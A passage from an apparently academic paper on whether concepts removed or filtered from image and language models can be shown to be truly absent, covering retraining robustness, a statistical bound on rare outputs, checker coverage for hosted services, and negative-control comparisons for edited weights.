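*Deep Ignorance* and *Opt-In Art* are compatible. The language models had to relearn a broad field full of separate facts, while the image model had to learn one way of rendering things it could already draw. How well filtering resists retraining probably depends on how much the model has to learn from the retraining examples. The concept of a parachute may fall in between, since a model trained without parachute examples would still have learned about fabric, rope and people in the air.

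### Evidence for complete coverage

No list of failed attacks can prove that a model has no path left. Saltzer and Schroeder call the prevention of all unauthorized use a "negative kind of requirement". Proving that a system meets it is hard because one has to show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Anderson makes the same point about teams hired to break into computers. A team can show that a system is insecure by finding a flaw, but if it finds none, the system's security is still unknown.

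Even on a single path, a perfect score leaves some room for doubt. If the concept appears with probability $p$ in each independent attempt, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero parachutes in 500 pictures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, and zero in 50 with a rate of up to almost 6%. These limits apply only to attempts of the same kind, not to a better optimizer or a path nobody has tried.

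For a hosted service, the design can partly support a claim of complete coverage. The operator built the routes into the service and so can list them, and outsiders can inspect the program to confirm that every picture passes through the checker before a user sees it. Tests then have to measure how often the checker fails, including against people who know how it works and can try many times. This evidence supports a claim such as "every route goes through the check, and the check misses fewer than 1% of pictures showing the concept", but not a claim that the concept can never appear.

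For released weights, the best evidence that a model lacks a concept would come from how the model was made. The developer would have to show that the training data left out the concept, estimate how much the filter missed, and account for every part of the model that came from elsewhere. A filter that reads only captions would miss a parachute in the background of a picture captioned "our beach holiday". The model could also pick up the concept by starting from another developer's weights or by training on pictures that another model generated. Similarly, Jang and colleagues' retrained classifier may have learned about birds from its pretraining.

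A developer who edits a finished model can't claim that it never learned the concept. The developer would instead need a negative control, meaning a model that was never taught the concept, and would have to give both models the same help on every path. If the edited model never does better than the control, even on tests adapted to the edit, the claim of removal becomes credible, though a new test could still overturn it.

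The models and tests needed for such a comparison now exist, but in separate studies. Rajan and colleagues trained image models without chosen concepts, and O'Brien and colleagues published matching language models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Lu and colleagues assembled a broad set of tests for edited image models. Running those tests on an edited image model and on one of the same design trained without the concept would show how much of the recovered concept comes from the weights.
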